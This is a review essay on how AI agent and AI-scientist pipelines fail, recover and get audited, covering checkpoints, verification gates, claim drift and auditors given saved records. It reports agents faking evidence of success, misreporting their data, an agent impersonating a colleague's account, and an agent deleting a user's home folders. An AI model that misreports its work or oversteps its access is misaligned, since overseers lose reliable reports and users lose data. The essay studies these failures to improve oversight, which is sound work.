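Those failures were visible, but six of the 11 listed changes address problems that raised no error. A quality check or an audit caught them. In one case, a summary had added up whole columns of wells instead of describing each well separately. In another, the experiment used a DNA-reading method that leaves one of the four bases without dye. Brieflow misread the barcodes without crashing, much as the cleaning script mishandled the new injury code, but the readings didn't match the list of known barcodes. The accident job had no such list to expose its missing rows.

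Some of the agent's proposed fixes did not fit the way the program was organised, so the maintainers adapted them during review before accepting them. One proposed fix was still under review when the paper appeared.

Di Bernardo and colleagues also reran five experiments that researchers had earlier analysed by hand. Brieflow-auto produced between 3.8 and 39.2 per cent more usable cells, meaning cells it could confidently match to a single gene. Di Bernardo and colleagues point out that this count includes any wrong matches. The agent tried many settings and kept the best, so the gain may come largely from more thorough tuning. Looser settings could in principle raise the count by accepting doubtful matches, though the share of barcode readings that matched the known list also rose in the two comparisons where both analyses had recorded it. Di Bernardo and colleagues did not separate the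 effect of Brieflow-auto from that of changes to the pipeline.

### Checking translated mathematics

Lean is a language in which a computer can check proofs. This check guarantees that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but that statement may differ from the one in the textbook. A mistranslated theorem can still be sound mathematics, so the error may leave no trace, unlike Brieflow's silent faults, which affected its quality figures.

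Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a pipeline that translates the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a large reference work published by the US standards agency NIST, into Lean. Agents first extract the equations and state them in Lean, then verify the statements, and finally prove them. At each stage, every equation must either pass the checks or go into a file with the reason it did not pass. Auditor agents go through these files, correct simple mistakes and leave the hard cases to a human expert. Corrected statements go through the checks again.

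The verification has three parts. In the semantic check, a language model compares the Lean statement with the original. A second model also translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the programmer's comments, and a judge compares that translation with the source. The numerical check evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points. The vacuity check replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the theorem's assumptions probably contradict each other, since any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions.

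One theorem about the zeros of a function (the points where it equals zero) passed every check except the last. The source lists the zeros by their distance from the origin, but the Lean version listed them from left to right. Some zeros lie arbitrarily close to the vertical axis, so a left-to-right list has no first entry, and the theorem's assumption could never hold. The proof still compiled, and every language-model judge in the comparison accepted the statement.

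Mei and Douglas also tested their checks on three collections of translated statements with existing labels. The table compares the checks' results, in percentages, with those of GPT-5.5 as the only judge.

| Collection | Accepted statements that were wrong: all checks | Accepted statements that were wrong: GPT-5.5 | Correct statements flagged: all checks | Correct statements flagged: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
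| Mei and Douglas's own | 4.8 | 15.7 | 45.1 | 17.6 |
| Beyond Compilation | 1.9 | 4.4 | 38.4 | 11.4 |
| ProofNet | 9.2 | 14.8 | 14.7 | 8.0 |

The combined checks let through fewer errors on all three collections, but on two of them they also flagged well over a third of the correct statements. Mei and Douglas consider this acceptable because the auditor agents can deal with many of the flags. Their own collection somewhat favours their method, because 76 of its 289 incorrect statements contain errors that the numerical or vacuity check had originally found.

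Some apparent false alarms were real errors. On Beyond Compilation, the numerical check flagged 41 statements that had been labeled "correct", and experts found a defect in every one. Most of these defects were in the original mathematics rather than the translation. The team also found misprints in three equations in the reference work, and the work's committee confirmed and corrected them.

The progress figures suggest that the gates don't always stop work from advancing. Of the library's 8,833 equations, the agents have stated 1,326 in Lean. Of those, 1,142 have a finished proof, but only 641 have verified status. At least 501 statements therefore have a proof even though nobody has established that they mean the same thing as the source. The rules allow this if the agents record the exception, so the verification gate is partly advisory, in Jarmak's terms.

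### Xcientist and claim drift

A translated theorem can be compared with a fixed source, but in automated research the claim and the work meant to test it can stop matching during a run. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this claim drift in *Externalizing Research Synthesis and Validation in AI Scientists through a Research Harness*. A run that drifts may produce working code and real results that no longer support its original claim.

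In one reported run, AI-Scientist-v2, the successor to The AI Scientist, proposed an add-on to improve existing models that forecast road traffic. But the program it ran implemented a new, standalone model and saved results for only one version, so the results could not show whether the add-on would help.

In Xcientist, a system built by Wang and colleagues, each stage of an experiment has a contract that lists its inputs, the folders where the agent may write, the required outputs and the condition for finishing. A worker agent does the task, and a separate validator compares the result with the contract. The worker keeps repairing its output until the output passes or the attempts run out. A written progress summary alone never satisfies a contract. If an idea has five components, the plan must include five tests, each with a different component switched off. A run that is missing one of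 these tests doesn't count as fully validated.

Xcientist's own traffic study began with a similar mistake. The task was to add corrections to the forecasts of an existing model, Graph WaveNet, but the first version replaced the model and performed worse. Later versions restored Graph WaveNet and changed only the correction. A component test then showed that removing one filter changed the average error by only 0.0019, so the system replaced the filter. The final version reduced the average error from 1.588 to 1.556. Drift still occurred, but the saved versions and tests show where it happened and what changed afterwards.

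To compare systems, Wang and colleagues audited the records of Xcientist, AI-Scientist-v2 and two others on three research tasks. A language model examined whether the literature supported each idea, whether the code implemented it, and whether the results supported the conclusions. For each of these links, they calculated

claim drift rate = (claims that conflict with the evidence + claims the audit could not verify) / claims examined

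Xcientist's rates ranged from 3.6 to 16.7 per cent and were lower than the other three systems' rates in all nine comparisons. In the conclusions of the traffic study, one of Xcientist's 28 claims (3.6 per cent) conflicted with the results. The other systems' rates were between 11.1 and 38.1 per cent.

The name of the measure is misleading, because a claim counts as drifted if its evidence is merely missing. Xcientist's highest rate, 16.7 per cent, comes from six claims out of 36 that the audit could not verify, and none of the 36 conflicted with the evidence. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on every unverified record:

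| System | Unverified records | Supported after the search | Drifted | Still unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xcientist | 26 | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| Three other systems | 172 | 113 | 34 | 25 |

About two thirds of the other systems' unverified records turned out to have support, so Wang and colleagues attribute most of Xcientist's advantage to records that let a reader check the claims. This checkability is useful in itself and close to Rasheed and colleagues' definition of auditability, but it doesn't establish that Xcientist makes far fewer false claims. The 34 drifted records do suggest some difference in accuracy.

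People reviewed 20 selected records, kept 14 of the automated labels and changed the other six to "supported", mostly after finding evidence the automated audit had not used. Wang and colleagues designed both Xcientist and the audit, and a system built to keep such records should do well on it. They acknowledge that the audit doesn't isolate the effect of the contracts or estimate how often drift would occur over many separate runs.

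### What a case report can establish

Doctors have long debated how much to learn from single cases. In *The clinical case report*, Nissen and Wynn (2014) say the main strength of case reports is that they reveal something new, which can lead to a hypothesis for a proper study. A 1961 letter to *The Lancet* was an early public warning about birth defects from the drug thalidomide. A case report can also describe events in more detail than a large study usually can.

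ISS-004 shows that an audit at a handoff can stop a valid but wrong file, and it describes the repair well enough for another team to copy the check. A single case can also disprove a general claim, although one success can't show that a set of gates catches every error. For example, the theorem with impossible assumptions shows that language-model judges don't catch every bad translation.

Nissen and Wynn also explain that case reports cannot give rates because they supply a numerator, the cases someone chose to describe, without a denominator. *Case reports describing treatments in the emergency medicine literature* describes a patient whose hiccups stopped after the Heimlich manoeuvre, a treatment for choking. The report should have stated how many other patients with hiccups had received the manoeuvre, whether or not it worked. Guan and colleagues likewise report four errors that the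 auditor caught, but a reader also needs to know how many it missed.

Authors and journals tend to prefer reporting successes. Nissen and Wynn cite a study which found that only 5 per cent of the case reports it examined in *The Lancet* described a treatment that failed. Of 435 case reports from dentistry, 99.1 per cent had a clearly positive outcome. Developers who publish accounts of their own AI systems have at least as much reason to choose favourable incidents, though all four teams here report some failures or limits.

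A case report also can't show what would have happened otherwise. As *The value of case reports* points out, a patient may recover despite a treatment rather than because of it. With ISS-004, the researcher in charge might have opened the map before publication and noticed the clustered stations without an auditor's help. To measure what the audit adds, the team would have to repeat comparable publications with and without it.

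The missing rates would be easier to obtain. EnviSmart's database already records handoffs and validation results, so staff could query it to count the packages the system checked and the packages it blocked. If they also logged every correction made to a published dataset, they would have a minimum count of the errors the gates missed.

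## Records of how agent runs fail and recover

Developers who publish case reports about their own systems tend to choose incidents that ended well. Users' reports on a project's public issue tracker, the web page for reporting faults in a program, show how checkpoints, undo commands and approval prompts behave in ordinary work. These reports overrepresent failures because users mostly write them when something breaks.

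### Recovery mechanisms in everyday use

Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, searched for public evidence about recovery in 50 systems, up to 9 November 2026. Twenty-six are coding harnesses, such as the GitHub Copilot coding agent. A harness is the program around a model that executes its tool calls and keeps track of its work. Another 12, such as OpenHands and n8n, are platforms for running long-lived agents. The remaining 12 are research systems, mostly prototypes, whose designers propose a recovery or reliability method.

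Hapuarachchi graded the strongest evidence for each of eight mechanisms in each system on a five-step scale. The lowest grade means the search found nothing. The middle three grades go to mechanisms that a project describes in its documentation, demonstrates in an example, or measures in an experiment. The top grade requires a report from an identifiable person who used the mechanism in a real run. Hapuarachchi found 128 such reports, at most one for each mechanism in each system, and none concerned a research system.

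The run fully recovered in 19 of these reports and partly recovered in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10.

| Mechanism | Reports of real use | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo of the agent's own work | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs good enough to support a repair | 25 | 7 |
| Retries (20), gates (7) and isolated environments (12) | 39 | 3 |
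| Compensation for external effects | 0 | 0 |

These figures are not failure rates, because a developer whose run resumes properly after a crash has no reason to write about it. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is issues on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. A rollback command that worked a thousand times and failed once could appear in the table as a single failure.

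The reports are more useful for learning how recovery goes wrong. A user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command to remove a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. Some users had to delete old lock files by hand before they could resume a session, and others got their session back without its settings. Human approval failed in 9 of the 22 reports about it. In one, a user of Gemini CLI clicked "allow always" to let a stuck installation continue, and the agent then ran a delete command on the user's home folders.

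Logs did best, with no outright failures. The comparison somewhat favours them, because a log restores nothing and so can hardly destroy work, and a person still had to read the log and repair the run. The result still supports saving traces, because the log let that person find the fault.

Gates have the least evidence from practice. All 38 harnesses and platforms document some kind of gate, but Hapuarachchi found reports of real use for only seven. The two AI models that did the initial grading agreed least on gates, though Hapuarachchi later checked every label against its source. The survey therefore can't show how well gates work in daily use.

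By contrast, the designers of the research systems state 56 recovery guarantees, 12 of them with a formal definition or proof, but Hapuarachchi found no evidence that anyone had relied on any of them in real operation. Three of these systems offer tested compensation for external effects, the method Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987. None of the 38 harnesses and platforms offers it. Langflow and Letta come closest by cleaning up their own records when a later step fails.

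### Restored states that never existed

Several of the users' complaints look like ordinary software bugs. But a system can also restore exactly what it saved and still leave the agent mistaken about its work. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems with checkpoints and identifies five ways this happens. The paper studies them as security problems, though all five can also arise by accident.

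The systems differ in what they save. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agent workflows, save the messages, results and progress they manage, but not the files the agent works on. Hermes and Cline save project files but not running programs. E2B gives each agent an isolated computer and saves that computer's files and memory together, including running programs. None of them saves the state of outside services.

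The simplest problem is an incomplete checkpoint. Suppose the framework in the accident job records that the cleaned table passed its gate, but the table is in a temporary folder that no checkpoint covers. After a crash, the system restores the record but rebuilds the folder from an older copy. The analysis agent then uses an unchecked table for its counts, relying on a pass that was recorded for a different table.

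A checkpoint can also combine files and context from different moments. For example, an agent may submit a faulty file without testing it because its restored conversation still shows that the repaired version passed. AgentRewind avoids this mismatch by saving files and context together. Cline lets users restore the files and the conversation separately, so users can create the mismatch.

Even a complete and consistent checkpoint can become outdated. If an agent saved a list of employees allowed to receive a confidential document, and one of them leaves the company before a rollback, the restored list is wrong. A rollback can also change the meaning of saved text. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in agents' saved states, such as "now" and "current state", that depend on when the agent reads them. An exact time or file version would keep its meaning after a restore.

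After a restore, the model also repeats its later decisions and may decide differently. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent checks a program with a random selection from a large set of tests. The first selection exposes a defect, but the run fails before the system saves the result. After the restore, a new selection misses the defect, and the agent releases the program.

Finally, a rollback can erase the agent's record of an external effect while the effect itself remains.

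Wu and colleagues measured how often these problems occur by running 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, restoring one randomly chosen checkpoint per run, and checking what was inconsistent afterward. The table gives the number of affected runs out of 347.

| Problem after restoring | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete saved state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 |
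| Parts from different moments | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 |
| Mismatch with the outside world | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 |
| Replay that takes a different path | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 |
| Unrecorded external effect | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 |

E2B avoided the first two problems because it saves the whole computer at one instant, but saving more of the agent's own state cannot prevent the other three.

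The counts are high partly because Wu and colleagues counted a run as a problem whenever something that could affect the task's outcome had changed, whether or not the outcome was wrong. A replay that takes a different path may still reach a good result. The figures in the last row are low mainly because few of the chosen tasks involved lasting changes at an outside service.

### A payment made twice

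Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices through a LangGraph workflow. An employee approves a £500 invoice, and the system saves a checkpoint that shows the payment as approved but not yet made. The next step submits the payment and then fetches the receipt.

Wu and colleagues produced a duplicate payment in a LangGraph workflow by having the receipt service return an error after the bank had taken the money. Because the step had not finished, LangGraph saved no new checkpoint. When the workflow resumed, it loaded the old checkpoint, which was accurate when saved but showed the approved payment as still due. The workflow then submitted the payment again, and the supplier received £1,000 on a single approval.

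Recording the payment before making it doesn't fix this, because if the system fails between the two steps, the restored workflow shows a payment that never happened and the supplier gets nothing. Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, interrupting each one between the action and its record. Resuming led to an error in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. These figures don't measure how often such interruptions occur.

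Changing the order of the two steps therefore cannot solve the problem without support from the outside service. A common form of support is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the service can recognise and ignore repeats. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark called LIMBO in which adding a key to every write lowered the share of duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent.

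When an agent retries, its language model writes the request again, perhaps with different details, so a key calculated from the first version may not match one calculated from the second. It is probably safer for ordinary code to create the key when the member of staff approves the payment and save it in the checkpoint, so that both payment attempts carry the same key. Many services that agents use don't accept such keys. For these, the workflow can check whether the action has already been carried out before trying it again, as Pang and colleagues' agents do, provided the service supports such a check.

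### The point of no recovery

Recovery also has to start in time. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how long recovery remains possible in coding agents that work through a command line. The study collected 1,794 complete runs, of which 1,184 failed, on 89 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, using seven models and three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on each run, and two people independently checked and corrected the labels for every failed run.

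Three points were marked in each failed run. The decisive error is the mistake that led to the failure. Lock-in is the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign is the first output that shows something is wrong. In half of the failed runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, lock-in by about step 12 and the first visible sign by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

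The time for a repair was often shorter than these medians suggest. In the median run, lock-in came one step after the decisive error, and in 39 per cent of runs there was no step in between. But 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

One agent had to enter a software project's folder and build a website there. At step 2, the command to enter the folder failed without any message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it was committed to building the site in the wrong place. It wrote every page there, and the first error message appeared at step 23, when it tried to save the finished site to the project. In a staged version, a gate that ran one command to check the current folder before building started would have caught the mistake.

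Lock-in is judged in hindsight. It shows that the agent did not recover, but Zhao and colleagues say they do not know whether it could have. A rollback could probably have saved some of these runs, since AgentRewind rescued some runs that had already failed repeatedly.

Only 18 per cent of the failed runs stopped soon after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues sorted the runs by what the agent mostly did from then on:

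| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs (%) | Share of all wasted steps (%) | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24 | 39 | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15 | 29 | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28 | 15 | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Agents wasted the most steps repairing the wrong problem. They had noticed that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it, so they needed help finding the source more than detecting the error.

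The last row understates how common fabrication was, because some agents fabricated evidence while spending most of their steps on something else. In 26 per cent of all failed runs, an agent claimed success with fake evidence. The fabrication began at or after lock-in in 84 per cent of cases, so it usually hid a failure that had already happened. An agent's final claim that it has finished is therefore least trustworthy when a run has failed and the team most needs to know, which is a strong argument for a gate that tests the artifact itself.

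Agents recovered from at least one error in 71 per cent of the successful runs, so mistakes alone did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Signs of trouble appeared about equally often in both groups. Agents responded to at least one of these signs in 92 per cent of successful runs, but in 37 per cent of failed runs before lock-in. The failed runs may have involved harder problems, so this difference doesn't prove that responding to the signs would have rescued them.

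Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an outside monitor could step in earlier. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of 600 runs, cut off at various points, and asked whether each had passed lock-in. Its alarms were correct 82 per cent of the time, but it detected only 18.2 per cent of the locked-in cases when given just the task's name, and 28.8 per cent when also given the main requirements. For errors where the agent had ignored a stated requirement, providing the requirements raised detection from 3 to 22 per cent. Bu and colleagues' inspectors showed the same pattern.

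The models date from 2025, and the best combination of model and harness solved 45 per cent of the tasks, so the exact shares probably don't hold for current agents. The study also leaves out the 1,197 runs in the original collection that crashed or ended abnormally. Checkpoints are most useful for these fail-stop failures.

### Where errors enter

The best-known collection of failed multi-agent runs is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built from 1,642 traces of seven frameworks. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. The first group comes from the system's design, as when an agent repeats a step or fails to stop when it should. The second arises between agents, as when one guesses a missing detail instead of asking for it. The third concerns verification, such as approving a wrong result.

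Other researchers have since used these types to compare failed runs with successful ones. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), incorrect verification occurred in 66 per cent of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 14 per cent of its successful ones. Some of that gap comes from the definition, since approving a result is more likely to count as a mistake when the result is wrong. Step repetition occurred in 71 per cent of failed runs and 59 per cent of successful ones, so it was a poor sign of failure.

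The MAST team, with researchers at IBM, also applied its failure types to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). They found an average of 2.6 types of failure per run with Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B. In the GPT-OSS-120B runs, a small early mismatch tended to set off others. Like Nguyen and Tran, they advise against letting the model declare success and call for outside evidence of a repair, such as a cleared alarm.

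MAST has two gaps that matter for staged systems. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), its traces come from systems whose agents share a workspace and an orchestrator, so they are less informative about agents that keep their information private. MAST also describes how a failure looked rather than where it began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found the label "incorrect verification" in 44 of its failed runs, which had five kinds of origin: a wrong decision in 16, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff in six, and misread information or a defective task description in the rest. A team that knew only the label would not know which stage to repair.

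*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026), a larger survey that included failures outside the agents, compared 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 from GitHub. In the GitHub records, 77.3 per cent of failures arose while the workflow was carrying out and refining its steps, against 30.7 per cent in the papers. Failures of outside tools and services accounted for 26.3 per cent of the GitHub records but only 2.8 per cent of those from papers. Planning and interpretation failures made up a larger share of the records from papers.

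Much of this contrast may come from what people can see and choose to report. Users can paste the error message from a broken connection into an issue, but they may not question a poor plan if its result looks plausible. Li and colleagues therefore do not treat their percentages as estimates of how often each failure occurs. Their GitHub search ended in August 2025.

The survey shows why the remedy for a failure depends on its source. A tool call can fail because the agent invented an argument or because the service is down, and the error may look much the same. Li and colleagues attribute 51.7 per cent of the GitHub failures to the agent and 47.5 per cent to outside conditions. If a service was temporarily unavailable, waiting and resuming from a checkpoint may be enough, but an agent that resumes with an invented argument will probably fail again.

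### Which controls would have reached the errors

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also examines what could have stopped each failure. Its sample is 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require web searches or calculations. Claude read each run in full, identified where the error began, and judged which controls would have detected the error and been able to affect it.

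Wrong decisions made with adequate information started 42 per cent of the failures, and fabricated facts, results or checks started another 26 per cent. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One verifier, for example, noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

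An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in the sample fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the old plan, and the same problem returned in another form.

| Control | Share of failed runs it would have reached (%) |
|---|---|
| Independent reviewer that reads the unused evidence | 74 |
| Task, limits and acceptance rules fixed at the start | 67 |
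| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43 |
| Rules for stopping a stalled run | 40 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38 |
| Human review | 33 |
| Tests | 21 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 |

The last row understates the value of checkpoints. A control counted only if it would have both detected the error and reached it, and checkpoints don't detect errors. Leaving detection aside, the annotator judged that returning to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 runs (37 per cent).

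In 56 other runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the annotator judged that a restored agent would repeat it. That seems right for a faulty task description, which would still be there after a rollback. The judgment is less certain for a faulty plan, because Wu and colleagues found that restored agents often take a different path, and AgentRewind gives the agent a note about its earlier mistake.

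The 74 per cent figure for an independent reviewer is probably close to an upper limit. It assumes that the reviewer would use the evidence in the trace, which the agents in these runs usually failed to do even when they had it. Nobody reran the tasks with any of these controls, and no human annotator checked Claude's judgements. However, where human labels already existed, Claude placed the origin of the failure within one step of the label in 59 per cent of cases.

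Some of the failures originated outside the agents. Magentic-One is a system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. Of 58 Magentic-One runs, 26 ended because the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of the 25, most often the one that browsed the web. An auditor who examined only the agents' messages could easily make the same mistake, so a trace should also record what the harness does.

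No run in the sample changed an outside system, so the 35 restores judged successful had nothing external to undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run from another collection that did change one. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, through the company's chat, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint would let it try again, but the account would still have the wrong name.

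## Experiments that compare auditors with and without the saved record

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that a saved record could help an independent reviewer find errors. Two studies have tested this by giving auditors a finished research report, either alone or with material saved during the work, and counting the faults the auditors found.

### Four faults that a finished paper can hide

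*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines Agent Laboratory and AI-Scientist-v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up as a paper. Researchers in this field divide their data into three parts: training data, which the model learns from; validation data, which they use to choose between versions of the model; and test data, which they set aside and use only once, to measure the chosen version.

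Luo and colleagues looked for four methodological pitfalls. Inappropriate benchmark selection means choosing easy datasets that make a method look good. Data leakage means that test data influence a model's training or tuning. Metric misuse means reporting whichever metric makes the method look best. Post-hoc selection bias means trying many versions on the test data and reporting only the best result, which is probably partly due to luck.

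The researchers invented a puzzle in which a model has to learn a hidden rule about rows of coloured shapes, so that it could not rely on answers memorised from the internet. They then gave each system a chance to commit each fault.

Post-hoc selection bias showed up most clearly. Each system has a step that compares finished experiments and picks the most promising one. Luo and colleagues gave this step five experiments ranked by their results, then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. AI-Scientist-v2 never picked that experiment with the original scores, but picked it in 49 per cent of 200 trials with the reversed scores. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1 to 10 per cent. A reader who sees only the winning experiment in the finished paper cannot tell how the system chose it.

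Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes changed the data they were supposed to use. Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the puzzles, which limited the expected score to about 80 per cent in half of the runs and 70 per cent in the other half. AI-Scientist-v2 reported 100 per cent in three of its 20 runs. In those runs it used a sample of the supplied data or made up its own, and it did not always mention this in the paper.

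The systems also chose datasets for poor reasons. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four of the 20 datasets on its list, however the list was ordered. AI-Scientist-v2 picked from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47 per cent of the time when it could see the best known score for each dataset, compared with 18 per cent when it could not.

### Adding the logs and code to the paper

To test whether an auditor could detect these pitfalls, Luo and colleagues collected 200 of the systems' research projects for each pitfall, half with it and half without, and labelled them by hand in advance. If the systems had rarely or never produced a pitfall themselves, the researchers inserted it. For data leakage, they changed a project's code so that the training data included the test data, and altered the logs to match.

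The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. It had to answer yes or no on whether a project contained one named pitfall, using a short list of signs to look for. It was given the task description and the paper in one condition, and the logs and code as well in the other. The table gives percentages.

| Pitfall | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper, logs and code | Faulty projects flagged, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
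|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5 | 72.5 | 87 | 42 |
| Data leakage | 45.5 | 80.0 | 83 | 22 |
| Metric misuse | 49.0 | 73.5 | 76 | 29 |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5 | 70.0 | 67 | 27 |
| Overall | 51.4 | 74.0 | 78 | 30 |

Half of the projects had the pitfall, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With the paper alone, the model did no better than that overall. The logs and code helped most with data leakage, probably because the code that splits the data shows whether the test data ended up in the training set. Luo and colleagues report results only for the logs and code together, so it is unclear which helped more.

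The auditor's 74 per cent accuracy would be less useful where pitfalls are rare, because it still flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. Suppose one paper in ten has a particular pitfall. Out of 1,000 papers, the auditor would flag about 78 of the 100 faulty ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right.

The test was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the auditor knew which fault to look for. But newer models would probably do better, and an error in one of the published prompts may have lowered accuracy somewhat. The prompt for post-hoc selection bias describes that fault correctly but ends with the question of whether the paper involves data leakage.

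Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Their results support this, because an auditor cannot make up for a missing record. But an editor who relied on the auditor they tested would have to investigate a great many false alarms.

### DiscoveryAgent's tree of checkpoints

Luo and colleagues worked with whatever logs the two systems left. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that organises its record for later auditing. The system works in rounds, each testing one hypothesis about a dataset. Within a round, a director agent sends one query at a time to other agents, which search the web or write and run code, and each returns a short report. Between rounds, a scientist can choose, edit or replace the next hypothesis, or let the system continue alone.

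The saved record is a tree, with a branch for each round and a smaller branch for each query. For every query, the system stores the agents' conversations, the intermediate results, the report so far, the settings, and a human-readable version of the query and its answer. For every round, it also stores the hypothesis, any alternatives the scientist could have chosen, and the round's report before and after the system merged it into a running summary of findings.

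Git keeps the history of the code folder, and each saved version is labeled with the numbers of the round and query that produced it. An auditor can therefore see both the agents' context at a given moment and the files that existed then. DiscoveryAgent does not seem to save running programs, but this is less necessary because the coding agent starts a new session for each query.

An interrupted run can resume from the same tree. If the round was complete, the system moves on to the next hypothesis; otherwise, it returns to the latest saved query.

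An audit agent is a language model with access to this tree. Its read-only form can search and read files but cannot change anything or use the web. A scientist can ask it where a number came from, which script implements a method, or why the director made a decision. Another form can also run code to reproduce a result or try a variation. It can read the original record but writes only to a separate folder, so its scripts stay separate from those being audited.

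### Fifty claims, half of them altered

Queen and colleagues tested whether this organisation helps an auditor find false claims. They used research by three systems that had analysed the same data on variable stars, whose brightness changes over time. The systems were DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos (an AI scientist that runs many investigations in parallel), and an ordinary coding agent that the researchers repeatedly prompted to continue.

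The researchers extracted 50 claims from each system's final report. They then made five versions of each list, each with a different random set of 25 claims altered to make the work look better. An alteration might raise a score, exaggerate an effect, remove a caveat, or mention a validation step that never took place. Claude models inserted the alterations and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models audited the claims, so that no model family did both. The auditor labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection.

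Queen and colleagues scored the auditors with F1, as Song did. It combines precision, here the share of flagged claims that really were altered, with recall, the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The strongest auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, had an average F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's record. Its F1 fell to 0.268 when it had only DiscoveryAgent's report. For comparison, an auditor that flags 24 of the 25 altered claims and one sound claim has precision and recall of 24/25, which gives an F1 of 0.96.

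Without the record, GPT-5.6-Sol's F1 of 0.268 was well below the 0.67 an auditor would get by flagging all 50 claims unread, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. It must have flagged very few claims, and its score is consistent with finding four or five of the 25 it should have flagged. It could answer "uncertain", which is the right answer for an auditor with no evidence, but the scoring counted this as a miss. The difference between 0.965 and 0.268 therefore reflects how much more the auditor could establish with the record, and is little evidence of how well it would have guessed without it.

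The same auditor scored 0.135 with only Kosmos's report and 0.315 with only the coding agent's. Adding each system's record raised these scores, but not to the level the auditor reached with DiscoveryAgent's record. The gap widened when weaker models did the auditing. Two of these, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna, came close to the strongest model with DiscoveryAgent's record but fell further behind with the other records. A team with a well-organised record may therefore be able to use a cheaper auditor.

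### Facts in the record that auditors missed

Kosmos and the coding agent both left substantial records. Kosmos supplied 50 folders of executed notebooks (documents that combine code with its output), transcripts and other files. The coding agent left a single working folder with chronological logs, code, data, results and figures. In the missed cases that Queen and colleagues describe, the record contained evidence against the false claim, but the auditors either did not find it or did not recognise it.

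One altered claim about Kosmos's work gave the share of stars with measurements in a certain colour band as 58.7 per cent instead of 44.3 per cent. Only three of six audits detected the change. The dataset summary did not contain the true figure and only pointed to the file that did. Another alteration changed the reported rate at which the model confused two rare types of star from 43 to 34 per cent, and five of nine audits detected it. The correct value was in a notebook's output but not in the main results table, where an auditor would naturally look first.

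For the coding agent, an alteration removed a warning that the researchers had used the same validation data both to choose a model and to judge it. All three audits missed the omission. To notice it, an auditor would have had to connect evidence from several experiments, because no single file contained it all. In another case, two of nine audits failed to recover inflated scores for rare types of star. Several summaries mixed results from different versions of the model, so an auditor could find a number without knowing which version it described.

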